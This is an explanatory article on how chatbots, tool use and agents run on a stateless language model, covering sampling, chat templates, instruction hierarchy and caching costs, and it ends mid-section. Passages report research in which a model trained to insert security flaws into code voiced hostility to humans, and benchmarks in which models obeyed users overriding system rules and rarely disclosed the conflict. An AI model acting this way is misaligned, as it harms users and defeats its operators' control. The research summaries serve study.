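# How chatbots, tool use and agents are built on a stateless language model

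## What a language model does in a single call

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of text and returns a probability for every unit of text that could come next. A call is one request to the model, in which text goes in and a reply comes out. According to ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, an article that draws on conversations with OpenAI engineers, the network cannot run a command, change a file or remember anything between calls. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents that edit code or search the web, by adding ordinary software that arranges many calls to the model and provides conversation, memory and action.

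### Tokens and weights

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word, and the model handles it as a number, which is its position in a fixed vocabulary of many thousands of entries. A separate program, the tokenizer, turns text into these numbers before the call and turns the model's output back into text afterwards. The same text can become more or fewer tokens depending on the tokenizer. One developer's forum post from 2026, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, cites Anthropic's migration guide as the source that a new tokenizer can use up to 1.35 times as many tokens for the same input. The number of tokens affects cost, since providers charge by the token, and how much text fits into the context window, which OpenAI defines as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, input and output together.

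How the network processes the tokens depends on its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) set during training. In the first stage of training, a program runs the network on a very large body of text and adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text. Further training makes it answer as an assistant. In ordinary use, the same weights serve every user and conversations don't change them, although some newer methods do change weights during use.

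### From scores to a whole reply

Each time the network runs, it produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores 5, 3 and 2. At temperature 1 the exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4, which sum to 175.9, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At temperature 0.5, dividing by T doubles every score, and the probabilities become about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002. At temperature 2 the probabilities are closer together, at about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change the probabilities, because only the gaps between scores matter.

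Software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. As the temperature setting approaches zero, this becomes greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, exclude unlikely tokens before the pick. For a long time callers could choose all three values, but some providers no longer allow this. For example, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature, top-k or top-p value that a caller sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

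The software running the model adds the sampled token to the end of the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. The loop stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of its reply, or when the reply reaches a length limit. An example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* limits the loop to one step. The caller asks a multiple-choice question about the Latin name for ants, supplies the start of the answer up to the bracket before the letter, and limits the output to one token. The model returns "C". Generating a 350-token reply takes 350 of these steps.

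The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If a model gives "The" a probability of 0.5, "cat" 0.2 after "The", and "sat" 0.1 after "The cat", the probability of the three words together is the product, 0.01. This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. Any distribution over whole texts can be factored this way, so writing one token at a time does not in itself limit what a model can write. The probability of a first word is also the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that begin with it. To predict the opening of a rhymed line very well, a model therefore has to take some account of how lines with that opening can end. Experiments are needed to find out whether actual models do this.

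### What "stateless" means

One can write a call as a function with three arguments:

reply = f(weights, input, randomness)

A model is stateless if its reply depends only on its weights, its input and the random draws used in sampling, and not on anything it processed earlier. In practice, even greedy decoding sometimes gives different replies to the same input, because servers process many requests together. The grouping changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two closely scored tokens is chosen. This variation is noise and carries no memory of earlier conversations.

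OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic also calls its main interface stateless, and callers normally send it the full history with every request. Both companies also offer ways to store conversations. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default and lets a caller continue from one by giving its identifier. Anthropic has a trial feature that keeps a conversation on its servers until five minutes after the last request. These features make the service stateful but don't change the model. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input to the new call.

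Information can therefore persist in four places:

| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | What happens if it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model learned in training | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | There is no model to call |
| Context | All tokens available in the present call | Until the call ends | The model cannot use them |
| Cache | Intermediate results for tokens already processed | As long as the provider keeps them | The server computes them again, at a cost in time and money |
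| Outside storage | Transcripts, files, databases | As long as someone keeps them | The information is gone unless another copy exists |

The KV cache saves computation, and the server could recompute everything in it from the weights and the tokens. A file in external storage affects a reply only after a program copies text from it into the context.

This account fits transformers, the design behind most current language models, in which each token position can draw directly on all earlier ones. Recurrent models instead carry a state of fixed size and update it at every token, hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), so the state after the last token has to represent the whole sequence. Each new call starts from a blank state unless the software loads a saved one. A loaded state is part of the input, so the definition above still holds. A saved state is more compact than a resent transcript, but it has lost detail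 that the transcript keeps.

### Is it "just a next-token predictor"?

The phrase accurately describes the interface. Both a base model and the most capable assistant take in tokens and output a probability distribution over the next token. People who use the phrase dismissively usually also mean that the system only imitates typical text, or that it never looks more than one token ahead.

The first of these was a fair summary of base models. Their training minimises −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over mostly human-written text, so a probability of 0.84 is an estimate of how often such text continues that way. Reinforcement learning changes the target. The model writes whole replies, a procedure scores them (for instance, by checking the answer to a maths problem), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A token can now have a probability of 0.84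 because replies containing it scored well, even if people rarely write it there. In *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* (2026), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues credit this two-stage recipe with most of the recent advances in reasoning. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects to the phrase because next-token prediction is one of several stages of training.

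Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls the emphasis on prediction "a confusion of levels". Evolution optimised the human brain for survival and reproduction, and at one level of description the brain also predicts its next sensory input. Neither fact explains much about how a person thinks. It seems right that we can't infer what happens inside a trained system from its training objective alone. But the analogy doesn't show that anything interesting happens inside a language model, and finding that out requires examining the model itself.

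*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, when it wrote a rhyming couplet. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features" that each tend to become active for one recognisable concept, and traced which features led to "rabbit". Some of the important features were active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line, and stood for "rabbit" and another candidate, "habit". The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

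When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", the final word also changed, but only if they did this at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, which set up the comparison. In a test on a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

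These are strong results for one model on one kind of task, but they have considerable limits. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their substitute network missed some or because the model does not always plan. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they presented the successes. Anthropic later repeated the couplet experiment on a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe its internal activity in words and another to turn such descriptions back into activity. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. When they changed the rabbit to a mouse and fed the resulting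 difference in activity back into the model, the rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The descriptions can also contain invented details.

Work on open models gives a more mixed picture. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). The larger Qwen-3 models met both conditions in simple cases. When the 14-billion-parameter model completed "Someone who handles financial records is", its features for "accountant" were active before it chose "an" over "a", and switching such features off made it worse at choosing "an". In couplets, however, the same model rhymed about 60% of the time, mostly by detecting that the line was nearly over and retrieving the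 sound from the end of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen could often change the rhyme by steering, but the words in between did not prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original words had.

The Qwen models wrote passable rhymes with little planning a line ahead, so the ability to rhyme is weak evidence by itself that a model plans this way. This undercuts a popular argument, made in the 2026 LessWrong post *next token prediction is a misleading term*, that a model which cannot go back and revise must plan at least a line ahead to write even half-decent rhymes.

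Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *What's the plan?*, reporting implicit planning in all 23 open models they tested, from 1 billion parameters up. In their most telling test, they deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. The model produced the rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the wording of the line had been leading up to it. They could also change the rhyme in every model by altering the model's internal activity at the last word of the first line. This result is harder to interpret because that word sets the sound to rhyme with, so the change may only alter what the model later retrieves from that word.

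Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated the two possibilities by swapping in activity from a poem with a different rhyme, at one position and one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-27B, a swap at the line break redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of samples (with only five pairs of prompts, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%). In every other model they tested, up to 70 billion parameters, swaps at the line break did almost nothing. Yet in the largest models a simple classifier could read information about the coming rhyme from that position, even though the models did not use it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the line break in four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. A similar swap, across all layers, moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without it. Jacopin reads this as a limit on the Haiku result, not a refutation, because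 both the models and the tools were far smaller.

So at least some models look further than one token ahead, but planning a whole line ahead is far from universal among the open models that researchers have examined. Hanna and Ameisen offer a reason to expect more of this planning in newer systems, though it is still a hypothesis. In ordinary pretraining, the program supplies the correct next token whatever the model predicted, so the model is penalized little for preparing a line badly. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words, so poor preparation lowers its score.

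This planning is consistent with statelessness. The plan for "rabbit" was a pattern of activity at the line break that depended only on the weights and the tokens up to that point. After the call, the pattern remains at most as a cache entry, and a later call that contains the same opening text will compute it again.

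## Formatting text so that the model answers as one speaker in a dialogue

A base model given only the question "What is the capital of France?" may not answer it. The model continues the text, and in many of its training documents, such as quizzes and exam papers, the next line is another question. In interviews and forum threads, an answer comes next, followed by another question, so the model may write both sides of a conversation until it reaches its length limit.

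Training as an assistant does not remove this behaviour. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting. The model treated the request as a line in a code notebook and, instead of a poem, wrote the rest of the file, including the Python version number.

The oldest way to make the model answer as one speaker is a dialogue prompt, which *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes. The builder writes a preamble that introduces a helpful assistant, adds some sample dialogue, and inserts the user's words followed by a cue such as "BOT:". The most likely continuation is then something a helpful assistant would say. Current chatbots replace the cue with a fixed format that uses special tokens. Developers train the model on dialogues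 in that format, and the serving software stops generation when the model produces the token that ends a message.

### The string the model receives

An application usually stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. System messages contain the builder's instructions, user messages contain what the person typed, and assistant messages contain the model's replies. The chat template, a small program that comes with the model, turns this list into a single sequence. It marks the boundaries between messages with special tokens, vocabulary entries reserved for this purpose.

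ChatML, a widely used format, needs only two special tokens. Suppose the builder's instruction is "Answer briefly", the user has asked for the capital of France, the model has replied, and the user now asks about Italy. With OPEN and CLOSE standing for the two tokens and ¶ for a line break, the model receives this:

OPEN system ¶ Answer briefly. CLOSE ¶ OPEN user ¶ What is the capital of France? CLOSE ¶ OPEN assistant ¶ Paris. CLOSE ¶ OPEN user ¶ And of Italy? CLOSE ¶ OPEN assistant ¶

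The string ends where the assistant's message begins, so the most likely continuation is a reply. The model writes "Rome." and then CLOSE, and the software stops generating text. If the software ignored CLOSE, the model could go on to open a user message and write the next question itself.

Other models use different markers. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* shows one conversation in ChatML and in the format of Meta's Llama 3.2, which puts the role name between two header tokens and adds a token at the start of the text. The original conversation had no system message, but both templates added one. Llama's contained a knowledge cutoff and the current date, and the ChatML one gave the model's name and who trained it. A chatbot's answer about its own name or today's date can therefore come from text that neither the builder nor the user wrote.

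OpenAI (2025) designed a more elaborate format, Harmony, for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Every assistant message in Harmony includes a channel name, which determines what the software does with the text.

| | ChatML | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's instructions | System message | Developer message; the system message holds the model's identity, dates and reasoning effort |
| Reasoning | No place of its own; some models mark it off inside the assistant message | "Analysis" channel |
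| Tool calls | Each model has its own convention | "Commentary" channel, with the name of the function |
| Answer to the user | Assistant message | "Final" channel |
| Closing tokens | One | Three: end of message, end of tool call, end of reply |

A reply in Harmony can consist of several messages. For example, the model may reason in the analysis channel, tell the user its plan in the commentary channel, and then call a tool. The end-of-reply token appears only when the model generates it. When the application resends the conversation, the template replaces that token with the ordinary end-of-message token. OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, including those the company added for Harmony.

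### Training the model to write the assistant's part

A template works well only if the model has learned what its markers mean. Developers usually begin with supervised training on complete conversations that contain good replies. The training program lowers the same quantity as in pretraining, but typically counts only the assistant's tokens:

Loss = −Σₜ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's replies, including the closing token, and 0 for everything else. In the example above, the reply is "Paris." If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the full stop 0.9 and CLOSE 0.5, the loss is 0.51 + 0.11 + 0.69 = 1.31. CLOSE contributes the most, so this example mainly teaches the model to stop there. The model still reads the system and user messages as context, but they add nothing to the loss, so it learns to reply to users without learning to write like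 them.

The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out that choosing which tokens count toward the loss is a separate step from applying the template, so a program can apply the template correctly and still choose the wrong tokens. For example, if the program leaves the closing token out of the loss, the model gets no training in when to stop.

Demonstrations give the model good replies to copy but no bad ones to avoid. In preference training, people or another model compare two replies to the same prompt. A common method trains a separate network to give each reply a score r, so that the scores predict the comparisons:

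P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If response A scores one point higher than response B, A wins about 73% of the time, and with a three-point lead it wins about 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to earn higher scores, which can reflect accuracy, tone or the refusal of dangerous requests. Developers can also use the scores to teach the model whose instructions come first.

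### Why the system message has priority

Most developers want the system message to override the user's messages when the two conflict. The architecture of a standard transformer doesn't enforce this, because the system message is part of the same token sequence as everything else, and the network can draw on all of it in the same way. A role marker matters only because the model has been trained to treat the text after it differently.

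*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) gives an example of such training. A separate model rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. To earn a reward, the model being trained had to follow the system prompt and reject the conflicting part of the request, while still helping with the rest.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how well this kind of training works. It used 499 scenarios in which a user's request conflicts with the system message, for instance by asking for a word that the system message forbids. Each scenario was run five times on each of 32 model configurations. On average, the models followed the system message 84.6% of the time. Among the twelve models with detailed results, GPT-5.4 did best at 98.3% and Qwen 3 235B did worst at 60.4%. The models passed 96.6% of similar scenarios without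 a conflict, so most of the failures came from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task.

Compliance varied widely by type of rule. Models stayed within a permitted topic 97.1% of the time but obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time. On a subset of direct requests to break a rule, compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system message also included an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. All of these models now have successors, which may do better.

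Unlike a user message, a system message comes first, has its own role marker, and usually reads like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tried to separate the effects of these differences by delivering the same text in different ways. They gave 14 open-weight models, from 0.6 to 122 billion parameters, conflicting instructions, such as different ways to capitalise the same field name. The models followed the first instruction 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages.

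The system role gave surprisingly little protection. When a policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system over developer over user messages, mostly followed the policy when they acted at all. For choices of tool or file location, however, all 14 models followed a policy less often, by 6 to 49 percentage points, when it was in the real system or developer message than when the same text was in a user message labelled as operator policy. When the models followed one of two conflicting instructions, they told the user about the conflict in at most 2.9% of replies. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) describes earlier work with a similar pattern, in which models often ignored the system role but complied strongly with wording that suggested authority or expertise.

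These results look much worse than those of McCauley and colleagues, probably for two reasons. Laddha and colleagues tested only open-weight models, most of them fairly small, and Qwen also came last among the twelve models above. They also used conflicts between equally reasonable instructions, where the text gives little hint that one matters more. The system message seems to be a strong default in the best commercial models and a weak one in many open models. It isn't access control in either case, so a builder who needs a hard limit has to put it in the software around the model.

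### Common formatting mistakes

Formatting errors are easy to mistake for a bad model, because the model usually still produces fluent text. Each error does tend to leave recognisable signs:

| Mistake | Effect on the sequence | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The application uses another model's template | The model meets boundaries it never learned | Simple requests may still work, but the model echoes the user, prints role markers or ignores the system message |
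| The tokenizer adds a start token that the template has already added | The text begins with two start tokens | Empty or odd replies, or a small loss of quality |
| The template does not open an assistant message | The sequence ends after the user's message | The model continues the user's message |
| The stop settings omit a closing token | The model ends its message, but the software keeps going | The model writes the next speaker's message too |
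| The template opens a new message after a partial reply | The partial reply looks like a separate, finished message | The model starts again and does not complete the text |

The duplicated start token is perhaps the hardest mistake to notice, since the printed text looks almost normal. It typically happens when a program converts the conversation to text and then tokenizes that text like an ordinary document. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* recommends doing both in one step, or turning off automatic special tokens when tokenizing the text separately. Raschka advises developers to print the tokens around every message boundary before a long training run.

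Experts make these mistakes too. In a public discussion of gpt-oss-120b on Hugging Face, one user found that the published settings left out the token that ends a tool call, so the model kept writing after producing it. Another user had followed OpenAI's guide by putting the end-of-reply token after every earlier answer, and an OpenAI employee confirmed that the guide was wrong.

The last mistake in the table affects prefilled replies, in which the caller writes the beginning of the assistant's message and the model continues it. The previous section used this method to get a single-letter answer to the question about ants. A caller who wants structured data can supply the opening bracket and the first field name. The template has to leave the prefilled message open, with no closing token or new assistant marker after it. Hugging Face's software has one setting to start a message and another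 to continue one, and returns an error if a caller uses both. If the model normally reasons before it answers, prefilling the visible answer closes the reasoning section before the model can use it.

### Who "I" refers to in a reply

The format determines which speaker the model writes for, but not what that speaker's "I" refers to. "I" could refer to the weights shared across all conversations, the computation running for one conversation, or the character that the template labels "assistant".

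Shanahan and colleagues prefer to describe a chatbot as playing a character, which is set out by the prompt and the conversation so far. They say it uses "I" as people do because most of the speakers in its training text are people. They also draw on *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which describes the model as a simulator that can produce many characters. At any point, many characters are consistent with the text so far, and the model does not settle on one in advance. Each new sentence rules some of them out.

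In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot may claim to have thought of an object. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. This happens because the chatbot doesn't choose an object at the start unless it writes the choice down somewhere in its context.

The same method helps distinguish between kinds of false statements. Repeated samples will differ widely if the model is making something up, but will agree if training left it with an outdated fact, such as the winner of the last World Cup. A model playing a deceiver might also give one listener consistent answers, but would need to tell different things to people who know different things. However, Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, and said it was unclear how further training affects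 their account.

Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In experiments they review, developers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, and it then expressed hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. Almost the same training data did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. This makes sense if the model learns what sort of person would give such an answer, because someone who inserts flaws without being asked is probably malicious, while someone who does so on request is following instructions.

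Some developers shape this character on purpose. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* traces the practice to Claude 3 in 2024, the first model Anthropic trained with an explicit character training stage.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give the most direct measurement of a chatbot's default character. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. In all three models, the roles differed most along a range with fantastical characters at one end and roles like evaluator and consultant at the other. The default assistant was almost at the evaluator and consultant end. Researchers can therefore locate a default character inside these models, and it appears to grow out of helpful human characters that the base model already represents.

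The character held during conversations about coding and writing, but drifted when simulated users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on this scale. Prompts that assigned a harmful role produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, and at most 4.5% of replies were harmful when the model received only the question. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant.

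They also tested a way to hold the character in place, by changing the activity h inside the network while the model writes:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction towards the assistant, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the present activity lies along it, and τ is the minimum allowed value of ⟨h, v⟩. For example, if v has length 1, τ is 3 and ⟨h, v⟩ is only 2, the formula adds one unit of v. If ⟨h, v⟩ is already above 3, nothing changes. In two of the models, this adjustment cut harmful replies to the role prompts by nearly 60% without lowering their scores on tests of ability.

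Other evidence suggests that training changes more than what the model writes as the assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a dangerous one. Continuing the user's message, the model wrote that the coin landed on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the dangerous one 1% of the time. Its base model had no such preference on average across variants of the test. This is hard to explain if the preference belongs only to a character who speaks in assistant messages. Anthropic is confident that the trained character is an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it is the whole explanation.

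On the present evidence, "I" in a reply is best read as the character that the weights and the current context produce together. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 32B was told to act as a debugger and then asked its name. It said it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers pushed its activity away from the assistant end, without changing the weights, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience.

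## Running a conversation by resending the transcript

A chatbot can refer back to what the user said earlier because the program around the model sends the whole conversation again with every new message. In pseudocode, the loop adds each message and reply to the list that the chat template formats:

```
messages = [system_message]
repeat:
    add the user's new message to messages
    reply = model(messages)
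    add reply to messages
    show reply to the user
```

Suppose a user writes "My name is Priya" (U1) and the model replies "Hello, Priya" (A1). The user then asks for 12 times 12 (U2), the model replies "144" (A2), and the user asks "What is my name?" (U3). With SYS standing for the builder's instructions, the program makes three calls:

| Turn | List the program sends | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SYS, U1 | "Hello, Priya" |
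| 2 | SYS, U1, A1, U2 | "144" |
| 3 | SYS, U1, A1, U2, A2, U3 | "Your name is Priya" |

If the program sends only SYS and U3 at turn 3, the name is nowhere in the input, and the model will normally reply that it doesn't know. It could still multiply 12 by 12, because it learned that in training. If the program drops U1 but keeps A1, the model can still give the name, since its own greeting includes it. To remove a fact from a conversation, a program has to remove every message that contains it.

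### Taking over, branching and editing a conversation

The list of messages is ordinary data, so any program that holds it can continue the conversation. The program can save the list and resume a month later, or send it to a different model, which then continues from replies it did not write. To branch a conversation, the program copies the list up to some point and adds a different message. The two branches don't affect each other.

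A program can also edit the list. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves. Suppose a developer changes A2 to "150" and then asks why the sum was wrong. The template marks "150" as an assistant message, just as it would if the model had generated it, and the model may well apologise for a mistake it did not make.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models whether they wrote the earlier assistant messages in a conversation. One version of the question asks whether the model wrote every word, while another warns that someone may have tampered with the transcript and asks it to reason before answering. The model has no separate record of its replies, so it can only infer the answer from whether the text looks like something it would write.

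Some providers now restrict editing the transcript. Anthropic's interface returns the model's hidden reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the program sends back with the history. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's newest models return an error if the program has changed anything before such a block. The rule applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 from 9 November 2026, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*. If the developer chooses to drop the affected blocks, the edited conversation goes through.

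When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction becomes one more message in the list. It affects later replies for as long as the program keeps sending it. A new chat starts without it, unless a separate memory feature has saved it. The correction doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can make the same mistake with the next user.

The mistaken reply also stays in the list beside its correction, and there is some evidence that such leftovers make later replies worse. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in real conversations, models often did about as well with a reduced history as with the full one. Many follow-up messages contained enough instruction for the model to answer without the earlier conversation. In maths problems spread over several turns, removing the model's earlier replies partly restored its performance, which suggests that premature answers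 had been interfering. Another model, GPT-5, graded the replies and agreed with human graders at least 90% of the time.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changed one assistant reply at a time and replayed the recorded user messages after it. Only some replies affected the outcome much, and these were spread across the conversation. The user messages stay the same when the reply changes, so the test becomes less realistic as the change gets larger.

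The full transcript is therefore not always the best input, but it is a sensible default because a program can't easily tell in advance which messages will matter. At turn 3 above, only the two oldest messages were useful.

### Keeping the history on the server

The provider can store the list of messages instead of the developer. OpenAI does this with stored responses, which a request continues through the previous_response_id setting, and Anthropic does it with message threads, a trial feature. OpenAI's Conversations API instead keeps one long-lived record, which a program can reopen from another session or device. Google's Interactions API also stores history unless the developer turns this off.

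| Where the history is | What the program sends | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| With the developer | Every message | The developer decides how long to keep it |
| OpenAI, previous response | New messages and an identifier | 30 days by default |
| OpenAI, Conversations API | New messages and an identifier | No 30-day limit |
| Anthropic, message threads | New messages | Expires 5 minutes after the last request; deleted within an hour of last use |
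| Google, Interactions API | New messages, an identifier, and the tools and system instruction again | 55 days on the paid tier, 1 day on the free tier |

The model receives the same conversation either way. As ByteByteGo explains, the server rebuilds the full context from what it has stored, and OpenAI still bills for all of it.

Keeping the history on the server reduces data transfer and preparation. In InfoQ's test with GPT-4o mini, a program that resent the history was uploading nearly ten times as much data per request by turn 9 as one that relied on the server's copy. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's server keeps earlier messages, tool definitions and already prepared tokens in memory while a connection stays open. The server can then tokenize only the new text, and some of its safety checks can also skip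 the old text. Together with other improvements, this made agents using the interface about 40% faster.

Developers have reasons to keep the history themselves. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was resending the full history with each request in January 2026. This kept each request independent and suited customers who did not allow OpenAI to store their data. By April, most of Codex's traffic used the open connection described by Yu and Nathan. That connection holds the history only in memory, and OpenAI says it is compatible with a ban on data retention. But the program still needs its own copy, because it has to send the full history if the server no longer has the earlier response.

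Server-side history also doesn't always include everything the developer sent. OpenAI carries forward a developer message from the first request, but instructions in the separate top-level field apply only to the request that contains them. Google requires the program to send the tools and system instruction with every request. If a developer sends a chatbot's rules only once, in a field that isn't carried forward, the model won't receive them after the first turn.

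### How the cost grows with length

Suppose the system message and other fixed text take S tokens, each user message takes u tokens, and each complete turn adds d tokens to the history, counting both the message and the reply. At turn k, the input consists of the fixed text, k − 1 earlier turns and the new message:

inputₖ = S + (k − 1)d + u

Adding this up over n turns gives the total input:

T = n(S + u) + d · n(n − 1)/2

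With S = 1,000, u = 100, d = 500 and n = 20, the first part is 22,000 and the second is 95,000, for a total of 117,000 tokens. The conversation is 11,000 tokens long, including the last reply, and the largest request is 10,600, so most of the total comes from resending the same text.

The second part of the formula grows with the square of the number of turns. Forty turns would take 434,000 input tokens, about 3.7 times as many as twenty. In a long conversation, shorter replies save more tokens than shorter system messages, because every later call includes each earlier reply. The number of turns in the formula is the number of model calls, so the formula also applies to an agent that calls the model many times within one turn.

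### The KV cache and prompt caching

Much of this repeated processing is unnecessary. In each layer of a transformer, the network computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of them a list of numbers. To process token t, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to t, and uses the results to mix their values:

outputₜ = aₜ₁v₁ + aₜ₂v₂ + … + aₜₜvₜ

aₜₛ = exp(qₜ·kₛ / √m) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ·kᵣ / √m)

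Here m is the length of each key, and the sum over r runs from 1 to t. The second line is the softmax again, which gives more weight to tokens whose keys match the query well. Nothing after token t appears in either line, so later text cannot change the keys and values of earlier tokens. The server can therefore store them in the KV cache and compute only the query, key and value of each new token.

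Prompt caching keeps these stored results after a call ends and reuses them when another request begins with the same tokens. The prefix must match exactly because, from the second layer onwards, a token's key and value depend on all the tokens before it. For example, the word "bank" has different keys and values after "river" than after "savings". If two requests share their first 900 tokens and differ at the 901st, the server can reuse the first 900 entries but has to recompute the rest, even if the remaining text is identical.

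The cache grows in proportion to the conversation's length, and for long contexts it can use as much memory as the model's weights, according to ByteByteGo. Providers therefore keep entries for a limited time. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, renewed each time a request uses the entry. OpenAI sets a minimum of 30 minutes for its newer models. Entries are also stored on particular machines, so a request that reaches a different machine may have to be processed from the start.

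In the 20-turn example, each call after the first adds 500 new tokens, made up of the previous reply and the new user message. Over the whole conversation, N = 1,100 + 19 × 500 = 10,600 tokens are new when the program sends them, and the other 106,400 are repeats. If new tokens cost w times the normal input price and cached ones cost r times, the bill in full-price tokens is:

bill = wN + r(T − N)

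Reading cached tokens at a tenth of the price, with no extra charge for storing them, gives 10,600 + 10,640 = 21,240. Current prices differ from this in both directions, because providers charge more to store tokens but some have cut the price of reading them:

| Pricing | New tokens (w) | Cached tokens (r) | Bill for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 1 | 1 | 117,000 |
| GPT-4o when OpenAI introduced caching | 1 | 0.5 | 63,800 |
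| GPT-5.6 and most later OpenAI models | 1.25 | 0.1 | 23,890 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 18,570 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.25 | 0.025 | 15,910 |

At Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, caching lowers the input cost from about $0.94 to $0.13. The 8,000 tokens of visible replies cost $0.32 with or without caching, so they are the larger expense once caching is used.

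These figures assume the user replies before the cache expires. If every pause outlasts the cache, each call stores the whole conversation again at 1.25 times the normal price, and the bill rises to 146,250 full-price tokens, more than without caching. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache lifetime, for which new tokens cost twice the normal price. With that option, the Fable 5.2 bill would be 23,860 full-price tokens as long as no pause exceeded an hour.

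Bolin describes the work of running the model as linear with caching and quadratic without it. This is a fair approximation of the processing, but the bill still has a quadratic part because every call includes a charge for reading the whole history. In the example, reading cached tokens starts to cost more than adding new ones at turn 25 if r is 0.1, and at turn 100 if r is 0.025.

### What breaks the match

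Anthropic places tool definitions first in the sequence, then the system message, then the conversation. The earlier a change comes in this order, the more the server has to process again:

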